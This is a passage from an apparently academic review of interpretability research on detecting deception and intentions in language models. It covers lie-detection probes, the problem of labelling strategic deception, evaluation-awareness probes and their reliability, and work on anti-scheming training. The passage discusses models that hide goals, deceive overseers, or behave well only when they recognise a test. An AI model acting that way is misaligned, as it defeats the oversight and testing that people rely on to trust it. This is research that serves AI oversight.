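The first gain, which looks the most impressive in the original paper, came mostly from changing the layer the probe read. When Kumar had the models answer in styles such as pirate, robotic and sarcastic, the probe for the largest model dropped to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.485. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the new probe scored 0.983 on four styles it hadn't seen. But the first probe read layer 27 and the new one read layer 34, where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921. Kumar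 acknowledges the difference in layers but still attributes the collapse to narrow training data.

The extra styles helped, especially with sarcasm, where the score rose from 0.793 to 0.932. But the kinds of questions and instructions to lie stayed the same. The result shows that a probe can learn to ignore style, but it doesn't show that a probe can transfer between role-play, instructed answers and MASK, where transfer had failed.

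Natarajan and colleagues tried to match the training instructions to the type of deception. They used Claude to write pairs of instructions for 16 types, including bluffing, concealment, evasion and white lies, along with more general variations in wording. The best probe improved on the original by only 0.032, and they had chosen it partly using samples from three of the ten test datasets.

Choosing a different probe for each dataset gave a larger gain, 0.108. Since the researchers chose these probes by their scores on the test itself, the gain is an upper limit, not an estimate of performance in a new situation. The best of 16 probes will also look better than the others partly by luck, so the researchers chose the best probe on half of each dataset and checked it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. So some probes do suit some datasets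 better, but to pick the right one, an overseer would need to know in advance what kind of deception to expect.

Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether knowing the type of deception is enough to choose the best probe, using a dataset they generated for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the original probe on 12 of the datasets but was among the top three on only 8. The labels for types of deception therefore give some guidance about which probe to use, but it is far from perfect. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data on their own 31 models, balanced accuracy rose for some models and fell for others, and the median fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

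Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept the training data the same and restricted what the probe could use. They collected activations from role-play on Llama 3.1 8B and found the 100 directions along which the activations varied most (the top principal components). A probe trained on role-play with all the activations scored 0.706 on concealed insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on those target datasets but limited to the 100 components scored 0.936 and 0.869. The components therefore contained information about both behaviors, but training on role-play led the probe to combine them badly.

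Next, they used labels from the target datasets to find the components that transferred best, but still fitted the probe on role-play data. With around 15 components, the probe scored 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on underperformance. This is evidence that role-play data can yield a direction that works on other datasets, but an overseer wouldn't have the labels needed to select the components this way.

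To select components without labels, Yoo and Skapars gave another language model the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. The model described how the two groups differed and rated how well that difference would generalise. Keeping the 19 components with the highest ratings produced the improvements in the table. This closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search that used labels for insider trading, but only 25% for underperformance.

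This remedy was tested under the hardest conditions of the four because the method had no access to the new situations or their labels. However, the evidence comes from only one model and one training dataset. The researchers also used the layer that had transferred best in earlier work, so some information about transfer may have influenced the setup. They didn't intervene on the components, so the descriptions may not match what the components do in the model.

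von Klinski and colleagues addressed obedience directly. They added questions to which the model had instructions to give the wrong answer, so that a true answer was disobedient and a false one obedient. The resulting probe scored 1.000 on the arithmetic test with brackets and on two similar tests. This is unsurprising, since they had designed the training data to remove those cues. The score of 0.976 on the characters is more informative because the training data contained no characters, though the task was still to judge short factual answers.

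They expect to find more such cues. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" passed all three tests almost perfectly, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Something other than the three known cues must have caused the low score.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant believes, so everything their flat-earther says about the shape of the Earth counts as a lie. They chose this definition because false information can harm users whatever the reason for it. The improved probe is therefore useful for detecting known falsehoods, but it should react the same way whether the model is playing a role or trying to deceive. It might also miss a model that deceives with carefully chosen true statements.

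### Nothing to score a detector against

All these scores depend on which responses are labeled deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the labels they need, because whether a response is strategic deception depends on the model's beliefs and goals. This problem affects every detection method, including those that use only the model's text.

Suppose a dataset has 100 responses labelled deceptive, but in 60 of them the model was only playing a part. A perfect detector of deceptive intent would flag the other 40 and appear to miss 60. A detector that flagged every statement the model knew was false would catch all 100. Researchers comparing the two on this dataset would choose the wrong one, and collecting more data of the same kind would make them more confident in that choice.

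Wrong labels can also make a good probe look bad. If Kumar's role-play data contains no real attempts to deceive and another dataset does, a probe for deceptive intent shouldn't transfer between them. Poor transfer shows that the probe doesn't detect whatever the labels in both datasets have in common, but models may still have a general representation of deceptive intent.

Smith and colleagues found signs that models treat some of the standard test cases as fiction. One prompt from MASK casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a scene from a story, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. The benchmark would label this answer dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction without intending to deceive anyone.

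Smith and colleagues then asked several models whether various prompts looked like ones they might meet in real use. Most models judged most MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from actual applications. Asked to guess the job of each prompt's author, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "AI safety researcher" for MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. The researchers acknowledge that these questions may themselves have made the model suspicious, so it may have had no doubts when answering the original prompts.

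Models can also give false answers because they are following instructions. In an early version of another dataset, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help them make a weapon, and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone trying to fool the user wouldn't announce it, so the model may have been looking for a way to refuse within the required format. Or it may have tried to deceive the user and failed to leave out its usual disclaimer.

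The third difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and assume that the model still holds it in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But when they told it to stop role-playing after a MASK prompt, it almost always gave its real identity. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a lie detector should not flag it.

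Asking the model what it believes doesn't reliably solve this, because a lying model may keep lying. Some models also give false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the first study, about four hidden behaviours it didn't have. It confessed to each in response to 17.5 to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

The simplest way researchers have tried to get around the problem is to detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. They then don't need to establish what the model was aiming for, but they still need to establish what it believed, so most of the same difficulties remain. When Cooney and colleagues checked an existing dataset of supposed lies by Llama 3.3 70B, an automated reviewer disputed the answer key behind 34% of the labels. The reviewer may also be wrong, but if many of the model's answers in those cases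 were correct, the dataset was counting true statements as lies.

A second approach takes labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is in little doubt. This works fairly well for now because current models need to reason in writing to carry out complicated deception. But it labels any deception the model doesn't write about as honest. A probe trained or tested on such labels might detect only the written plan, which an overseer could read without a probe.

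Researchers can also train a secret into a model, as Cooney and colleagues did, but then they have to show that the model believes it. A model trained to deny knowing the user's gender might have learned only to give that reply. Cooney and colleagues checked this with questions that required the model to use the belief without asking about it directly, such as translations whose grammar depended on the user's gender. Their Qwen 3.6 27B models acted on the intended belief in 78% of such cases, which is good evidence that they had learned more than a memorised denial.

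Even so, Cooney and colleagues point out that the procedure is circular. Proving that a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that some method can detect, which leaves out the hardest ones. In their own study, they kept only cases where the belief appeared in the chain of thought. A language model that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because of this selection.

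Another option is to hope that detectors trained on simple lies will also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could tell whether they did, and that a developer would want good evidence before halting a deployment because of an alarm. They don't claim that the detectors will fail.

Cooney and colleagues suggest that auditors use a detector as one source of clues among many, and that researchers score it by whether it helps auditors find harmful behaviour. This more modest use avoids part of the problem, because the detector is useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. But it couldn't support a claim such as "this model doesn't believe it has a hidden goal", which would require far more reliable evidence about the model's beliefs.

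Researchers may get better labels from models that take actions as well as make statements. If the purchasing model tells its manager that A is cheapest but enters a lower price for B in the accounts, the entry is evidence of what the model believes, without the need for a probe. Researchers could then vary what the manager knows and what the model stands to gain, and see whether the false claim appears only when it would deceive the manager and benefit the model. Smith and colleagues recommend such counterfactual tests, but warn that more realistic settings also allow more innocent explanations. For example, the model might have copied the two prices from different documents without comparing them.

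## How much of a probe result belongs to the prompt

A deception probe's scores depend heavily on the instructions researchers use to build it. If the same is true of other probes, a difference between two models' scores may come from the prompt rather than the models. Researchers have studied this most closely for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or only internal, that it is being tested. Safety tests are less informative if a model can recognise them, so it matters whether larger models are better at recognising them. Two studies used probes to test this and reached opposite conclusions.

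### A probe score as a measurement

A medical student's mark in a clinical exam depends on the student's skill, but also on the examiner, the case and the actor who plays the patient. Generalizability theory is a statistical method for separating these influences. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, describe each kind of choice, such as which examiner to use, as a facet of the measurement. A student's "universe score" is the average mark over all the examiners, actors and cases that the exam could have used.

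With a probe, the model takes the student's place, and the facets include the test items and the wording of the prompts used for the probe. Suppose a small model scores 0.70 and a large one 0.75 with one wording. If another wording gives 0.80 and 0.85, the wording affects the scores, but the large model still leads by 0.05. If it instead gives 0.85 and 0.80, the wording also determines which model scores higher. Statisticians call this an interaction between model and wording.

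For k wordings and n sets of test items, the reliability of a ranking is

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between the models' universe scores. W is the variance from the interaction between model and wording, I is the variance from the interaction between model and items, and R is the remaining variance. The result, called the generalizability coefficient, lies between 0 and 1, and 0.80 is a conventional target. Suppose M = 2, W = 6, I = 1 and R = 1. With one wording and one set of items, the coefficient is 2/10, or 0.20. Using a hundred sets of items with one wording raises it only to 0.25, because the models still respond differently to that wording. Using a hundred wordings with one set of items raises it to 0.65.

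This coefficient leaves out effects that shift every model equally, because they don't change the ranking. For claims about a model's absolute score, Tavakol and Brennan recommend a stricter coefficient, Phi, which counts those effects as error too.

### Thirty-six versions of one probe

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied this theory to evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task text was identical throughout, so any difference between a model's average activations under the two framings in a pair could come only from the framings. Noël then used each pair's difference-of-means direction to separate 400 other prompts, labeled as testing or deployment in the Situational Awareness Dataset. The score was the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any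 layer, so AUROCs of 0.30 and 0.70 both count as 0.20.

The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models. Every row uses the same test framing, which describes a trial that an oversight team is monitoring.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a live job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
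| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who contrasted the test with a live job would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, and one who contrasted it with a private chat would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

With only four models, such correlations could easily be noise. To check, Noël split the 400 prompts in half and calculated each pair's slope separately on each half. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples, so the trends do depend on the framings. Positive and negative correlations also both appeared in the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families, although 67% and 83%, respectively, were positive.

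The directions also changed with the framing. Two directions from the same pair, built on separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would be almost at right angles, so the pairs have something in common. This could be the idea of being tested, or just vocabulary that several framings share.

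Differences among the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. The reliability of the usual design, with one framing pair and one sample of items, was 0.018. Adding items could raise it to at most 0.021, while adding framings could raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a reliability of 0.80 would take about nine framing pairs, but only if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

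Low reliability doesn't by itself mean that the probe is bad, because even a perfect probe would measure no variance between the four models if they were all equally aware of being tested. But the published scores for these models differ by up to 0.102, while their averages over Noël's framings differ by only 0.023. Someone comparing the published scores could therefore easily see differences that disappear under other framings.

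### The two studies that disagree

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that evaluation awareness rises predictably with size. They left out Qwen models, whose results didn't fit the pattern, and cited reports that these models had seen some benchmarks during training. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen among 11 models and found no such pattern. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it went up and down as size increased.

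Both published correlations lie within the range that Noël produced by changing only the framing, so one method can lead to either conclusion, but this doesn't show that framing caused the disagreement. The two studies probably used the same questions, since both built their probes from sets of 203 contrasting items and followed the same earlier work. A simpler explanation is that they tested different models. Noël notes that the studies shared only the Gemma and Llama families, and that the models came from different generations.

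Technical details may also have contributed. Chaudhary and colleagues found that one model's score dropped substantially when they changed its chat template, the standard format for marking who is speaking. Noël compared 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers counted and how the prompt file encoded line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

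Both teams had released their data, so Noël could recheck their main claims. Choosing the best of many layers inflates a score, because some layer will do well by chance. Correcting for this lowered the correlation in Chaudhary and colleagues' study only from 0.600 to 0.561, so the upward trend remains. Manek's main finding was that the highest-scoring layer moves from late in the network to early as Qwen and Gemma models grow. This is less secure, because when Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer ranged over 26% of the network's depth in the median case and up to 83%. Noël also found two released files in which layers and items seem to be swapped, and the sign of one published correlation depends on which arrangement is right.

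### What a meaningless direction can score

Of the 400 test prompts, those labeled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the rest are real user requests. A classifier given only the words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Any direction that responds to format could therefore score well on these prompts without representing anything about being tested.

To measure how well meaningless directions score, Noël took the contrasting items that Manek had released and randomly swapped the two labels within some of the pairs before calculating the direction. As in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, this leaves the texts and the scoring unchanged but removes the information about which answer indicates a test. The meaningless directions reached 70 to 116% of the published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190,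 and the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one prompt format and 0.203 with another. Manek's released code contains both formats and no record of which one produced the published results. Three of the four models clearly beat the control with one of the formats, but none did with both.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer in six more recent models with up to 49 billion parameters. But 0.7 is 0.2 from chance, about the same distance as the meaningless directions in Noël's control, so that figure alone can't show that the models represent being tested.

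Better training data can remove some of the cues. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the format of a prompt from its purpose. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and user requests. Another was also trained on user requests in the format of benchmark questions and on lines of conversation from a benchmark. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

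| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversation from a benchmark | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four types | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual probe detected the format almost perfectly. The improved probe no longer relies on format alone, but it may have learned to recognise the four sources instead. A language model rewrote the user requests, which could have left traces of its style, and the conversational lines all came from one dataset. Those lines are also questionable examples of evaluation, since an ordinary line of dialogue need not suggest a test. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are proxies. Testing the probe on sources absent from its training data would show whether it had learned more than where the prompts came from.

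### Which results survive

Noël's criticism concerns what the score measures and doesn't settle whether models represent being tested. The main calculation covers only four models, all from one family and none with more than 7 billion parameters, and almost all of the analysis concerns one concept. In Qwen3 and OLMo-2, the model accounted for more of the variance, 3.2% and 13.1% respectively. Noël also designed the framings, and other researchers' framings might vary more or less.

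Reliability estimates from only a few models can be very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated the reliability of five models' safety scores across four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software through which a model receives and carries out tasks). The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

The criticism applies most to claims that compare models using one set of prompts. It applies somewhat less to Cooney and colleagues' finding that lie detection works better on more capable models, because all four of their detectors showed the trend. It applies even less to predictions about a single model's behaviour, provided they hold on new prompts. The probes for tool calls, for example, were trained on what each model did across many different requests. They might still be detecting whether a suitable tool exists, but that problem is separate from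 the choice of framing.

Results from interventions don't depend on how well a direction separates two sets of prompts. When patching makes Gemma-3-27B rhyme with "fear" instead of "fright", the evidence is the change in the output. But the results can still depend on the prompt, as function vectors depended on the question format. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a Qwen model, removing a few heads damaged its answers to questions about adding and subtracting times. Restoring the most important head's activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved this activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the answer to the addition rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control that used an activation from a prompt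 with the same operation as the target. The activation therefore carried something general about the prompt, not the model's choice to add.

The same problem affects attempts to find out what a model wants by asking it. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked models about 15 outcomes, including being shut down and losing their memory between conversations. Hung used five kinds of question, such as a choice between two outcomes or a request to predict the model's own choice. Five of the eight models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. Only 12.4% of the variance that distinguished one model from another held across the kinds of question. The reliability of the average over all five kinds was 0.348, and Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 kinds. A preference stated in response to one kind of question is therefore weak evidence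 of an aim that would also show up when the question changes.

### From one model to another

Generalizability theory treats the models in a study as a sample from a larger population, but Trott points out that interpretability research has no defined population. Developers build models for commercial or research purposes, not to represent the range of possible models. A researcher who finds a mechanism in GPT-2 therefore has no clear basis for saying which other models should have it.

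In Noël's data, the choice of models changed the measured reliability of comparisons between model families. With a single framing pair, reliability was 0.00002 for three families and 0.640 after Noël added a fourth, SmolLM2. It rose because SmolLM2 contains only models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, which made the families differ more in size, not because the probe had improved. Noël therefore doesn't treat 0.640 as the probe's reliability.

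Even with a clearly defined population, researchers would need criteria for deciding whether two mechanisms are the same. The table applies Trott's five criteria, which he calls axes of correspondence, to the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma-3-27B.

| Axis | What a second model would need to have |
|---|---|
| Functional | Heads that copy the rhyme from the last word to the newline |
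| Positional | Such heads at a similar depth in the network |
| Developmental | Such heads appearing at a similar point in training |
| Relational | Similar connections between these heads and other components |
| Configurational | A similar geometric arrangement of weights or activations |

Trott considers function the minimum requirement for calling two mechanisms alike and the other axes additional evidence. For an overseer, function matters most. If two models conceal a goal, it matters little that one represents it in layer 20 and the other in layer 40, as long as the overseer can find both representations.

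In his study of heads that attend to the preceding token, Trott gave each head a score:

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, and A(i, j) is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. A head that always attends to the preceding token scores 1. Trott calculated the scores at 16 points during each training run of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using sentences from ten English stories.

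One curve over training time explained 95% of the variation in the highest score per model. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their scores rose faster and further. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for runs of the same model size and 0.95 for runs of different sizes. The similar timing of the rise in every run is better evidence of a shared pattern than these correlations, because any two curves that start low and rise to a plateau will correlate strongly.

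In the smallest models, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Unlike the timing results, the position results also depended on how Trott measured attention. Trott identified the heads by where they attend and didn't test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the study provides little evidence on the functional axis.

Later work on other heads found a similar pattern. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied how small Pythia models learn to interpret ambiguous words. Performance developed in much the same way across random starts, but the layer containing the key heads varied.

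Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured this variation more directly in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained up to 50 copies of the same small model from different random starts, then matched each head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, still far shorter than in most real tasks. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads. This is encouraging for probes, which usually read the residual stream, but less so for explanations that depend on particular heads in the middle of a network.

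Trott argues that even if automated tools could search every new model for its mechanisms, researchers would still need criteria for deciding whether two models have the same mechanism. They would also have to test each model separately. Bali and colleagues' copies had the same architecture and training data, but their middle layers still differed. Gemma and Claude differ in far more than their random starting weights, so a state that resembles an intention in one is weak evidence about the other.

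## From one setting to a general intention

An interpretability experiment usually studies one kind of task. To conclude that a model has a general intention, such as an intention to deceive its overseers, researchers need an argument with at least five premises:

1. An internal state tracks the model's choice in one task.
2. The model uses that state.
3. The state plays the role of an intention in that task.
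4. It keeps that role in other settings.
5. It governs what the model does in those settings.

Experiments support the first premise in many tasks and the second in fewer, and have barely tested the third. But suppose that all three are true, and that researchers have found a state that makes the purchasing model favour supplier A in its memos. Suppose also that this state passes every test of intention they can think of.

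The fourth premise would still be false if the state had no effect when the model negotiated by email, or if it only registered that someone had mentioned A. The fifth could be false even if the fourth were true. During an audit, the state might push the model towards A while an instruction to take the cheapest offer pushed it harder away from A. The model would then have the intention, but an overseer who used it to predict the model's choice would be wrong.

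### The case for looking inside

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) compare two philosophical views of beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationists hold that a system has these states if they best explain its complex behaviour, whatever happens inside it. Representationalists require internal states that represent the world and play the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein expect it to be easier to settle whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions on the representationalist view, because researchers have "perfect internal access" to the models, whereas behavioural evidence is more limited than it is for people.

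Researchers have good reason to use internal evidence, because they can record every activation, run the same input again and change a single vector, which no neuroscientist can do with a person. Internal evidence could also distinguish motives that lead to the same text. But researchers can record activations without knowing what they represent, and only people with a model's weights can record them at all.

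Goldstein and Levinstein recognise that internal access doesn't establish the fourth premise either. A slight change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. They think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. It affects both views, because even a representationalist may not count a representation as a belief if it doesn't guide behaviour stably across prompts.

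They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own goals. An instance playing chess wants to win, while another may want to write a good poem. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. A model that tells two users opposite things may then be lying to one of them, so its inconsistency wouldn't show that it has no beliefs.

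If the first reply is right and each conversation produces a new agent, an intention found in one conversation is weak evidence about the next. If the second is right and the model always wants to please the user, it does have a general intention, but not the one the experiment identified. The purchasing model, for example, might favour A only because its manager likes A. The second reply could also fit almost any result, since almost any answer would please someone. To test it, researchers could tell the model that its manager now prefers B and see whether the state that favoured A disappears.

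### Starting narrow and widening the task

Cognition researchers often defend artificial tasks as a first step. They establish an ability where they can control the alternatives, then make the task more realistic. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to theory of mind, the ability to understand behaviour in terms of mental states.

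In Moore and colleagues' game, a player has to persuade a target to choose one of three proposals by revealing only some of the facts about them. The target is a program with fixed preferences that treats whatever the player says as true. The researchers acknowledge that real people don't behave like this, but they made the target simple on purpose. They know exactly what information and preferences it has, so a player can't succeed just by repeating persuasive arguments learned elsewhere. They leave more realistic conversations to later work.

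When players could see the target's knowledge and preferences, o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, won 78% of its games, compared with 22% for people. When players had to find them out by asking, people won 29%, while o1-preview did significantly worse and didn't clearly beat a baseline of 10%. It usually failed because it revealed facts without first asking what the target knew and liked.

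One change to the task reversed the ranking of o1-preview and people. Anyone who had seen only the first condition would have expected o1-preview to beat people in the second as well. Because the researchers had changed only one thing, they could investigate why the ranking reversed. In a further version, o1-preview had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking and revealing, and it won 80% of 20 games. So it could use the target's answers when the format made asking an obvious option. More recent models may not have this weakness.

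The same approach would work for the fourth premise. Researchers could test whether the state that favours A still affects the choice after they reword the memo, then with a third supplier, then in an email negotiation, and finally where the model places real orders. If the effect disappeared at one of these steps, they would know which change was responsible. A narrow experiment is therefore a reasonable place to begin, but its success doesn't show how many of the later tests will succeed.

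### Uniformity

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate where researchers expect the model to have true beliefs. It should be coherent, so that a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true represents the negation as false. The model should use it to produce its output. And it should be uniform, so that the same kind of representation works across different domains. They include uniformity partly for practical reasons, since a belief should help researchers predict what a model will do in many areas.

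A representation that fails these conditions can still look convincing on the data used to find it. Some early probes identified true statements with more than 80% accuracy, but their training data contained no negated sentences. After Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell to 40–60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

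An intention would be uniform only if the state that favours A in memos also did so in emails, order forms and news summaries. The model could represent that one aim with a different vector in each format, as Opiełka and colleagues found for relations such as antonymy. Researchers would then have to show that the vectors belong to one intention rather than to separate habits with similar effects. One way would be to tell the model that A has gone out of business. A single intention should then lapse in every format, while separate habits might persist in formats where nobody had mentioned the closure.

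Intentions are harder to test than beliefs. Researchers can check a belief probe against settled facts, but they have no similar list of a model's known intentions. The closest equivalent is a simple instructed goal, such as finding the cheapest flight. A probe that identified such goals across many tasks would be a good start, but it might miss goals that a model acquired in training, as some deception probes missed lies that researchers had trained into models.

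Intentions also don't have to be active all the time. A probe should be able to detect a belief about Paris whenever Paris comes up, but an intention to mislead auditors might be active only when there is an auditor and something to hide. If a probe doesn't detect that intention during a conversation about cooking, this is little evidence that the model lacks it. Experiments are informative in settings where the intention, if the model had it, would affect its choice.

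### What behaviour can separate

Friedman and Duede extend their objection about Claude's rhymes to all research of this kind, which they think should start from behaviour.

Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. In the sense they take from Bratman, accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of the trial while privately doubting it. If the manager tells the purchasing model to assume that A delivers in five days, the model can use this figure in all its plans without representing it as true.

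Beliefs respond to evidence and stay mostly the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. Researchers could therefore tell the two apart by changing the evidence or the stakes and observing what the model does. Suppose a late delivery would now shut down a hospital. A model that had only accepted the five-day figure might order from a second supplier as a precaution, but a model that believed the figure should have less reason to. An ordinary truth probe may give the same score in both cases, since accepted claims also influence output, fit together with other claims and can appear in many domains.

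The same problem arises for intentions. A model may pursue quick delivery because it has that aim, or because the manager asked for it this week. During that week, either reason could produce the same plans and the same resistance to distractions.

This example shows that researchers need data in which the stakes and the evidence vary, but it gives them no reason to stop recording activations. If one state tracked what the model accepted and another tracked what it continued to rely on when the stakes rose, researchers would have better evidence of the difference than behaviour alone could give. Friedman and Duede say that designing a dataset for such a probe would be a research task in itself, which is true but isn't an objection in principle.

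They also draw a parallel with a 2017 paper by John Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that neuroscience had come to focus too much on neural circuits and too little on behaviour. Studying an ostrich feather alone would never suggest that birds fly. In a more detailed example, weakly electric fish sense their surroundings through electric fields, and when two meet, they adjust their fields to avoid interference. Researchers had mapped this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such signals mostly came from communication, whereas prey produced signals over a small area. When they applied small-area signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

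Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake by choosing contrasts that are convenient in the laboratory but have no special importance to the model. The fish researchers learned which signals to use by observing behaviour, then found the mechanism by looking inside the fish, so their work doesn't support studying behaviour instead of internal mechanisms. Friedman and Duede accept combining the two, though they think interpretability will provide less than half of the explanation.

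Friedman and Duede recommend a behavioural study by Geng and colleagues (2025), in which models gave their views on political and moral questions and made related choices, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the question or read about it, both their stated views and their choices had shifted significantly. This finding is useful to anyone deploying a model in long conversations, but it doesn't show whether the models changed their beliefs or adapted to what the conversation seemed to call for. Friedman and Duede reply that the finding matters either way. The difference still matters to an overseer, because a model that was only adapting may change back in the next conversation.

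They also accept that behaviour in one context may not continue in another, and they regard the resulting slower progress as a virtue. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but the behavioural approach doesn't establish the fifth premise either. It recommends testing each new setting, and an overseer often has to decide before that is possible.

### When models know they are in a test

Behaviour is weaker evidence of motive if a model acts differently when it recognises a test. Friedman and Duede recommend "severe" tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. A test of honesty isn't severe if a dishonest model can recognise it and behave well.

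Suppose that a model is equally likely to be honest or two-faced. An honest model never misbehaves. A two-faced one behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and misbehaves in a fraction m of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises a share r of all tests, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

q = [1 − m(1 − r)]ⁿ

After the model passes n tests, the probability that it is two-faced is q/(1 + q). With m = 0.1, r = 0.8 and 100 tests, q is 0.13, so the probability falls from 50% to about 12%. If the model recognises 99% of tests, q is 0.90, and passing all 100 lowers the probability only to 47.5%. If it recognises every test, the probability stays at 50% however many it passes.

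In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of this drop may have come from better recognition of tests rather than from the removal of whatever motive was behind the actions. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that someone might be testing them, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common.

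Internal evidence can help here. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (September 2025), Anthropic looked for representations related to evaluation awareness and suppressed them during safety tests. In some cases, misbehaviour became more common. Behavioural tests alone would have missed this, because they didn't show how the model would act without those representations.

The result supports the limited conclusion that something related to recognising a test contributed to the good behaviour, but it doesn't show that Claude was hiding an aim. The suppressed representations may also have carried information about whether a scenario was fictional or suspicious, and a model that no longer notices anything suspicious may be less careful. Researchers could check this by suppressing general caution separately, or by testing whether the same intervention increases ordinary mistakes. They would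 also need to know that the representation meant the same thing in each scenario, which raises the fourth premise again.

A probe might therefore detect a motive that a model hides from a behavioural test, but it would need reliable labels, which deception probes also lack.

### States tied to a role

A model may have no general intention, only states that work like intentions within a role or a conversation and have no influence outside it. Philosophers have proposed something similar for human beliefs. On "fragmentation" accounts, which Friedman and Duede mention, a person can have different beliefs available in different contexts, so a single list of their beliefs would be misleading.

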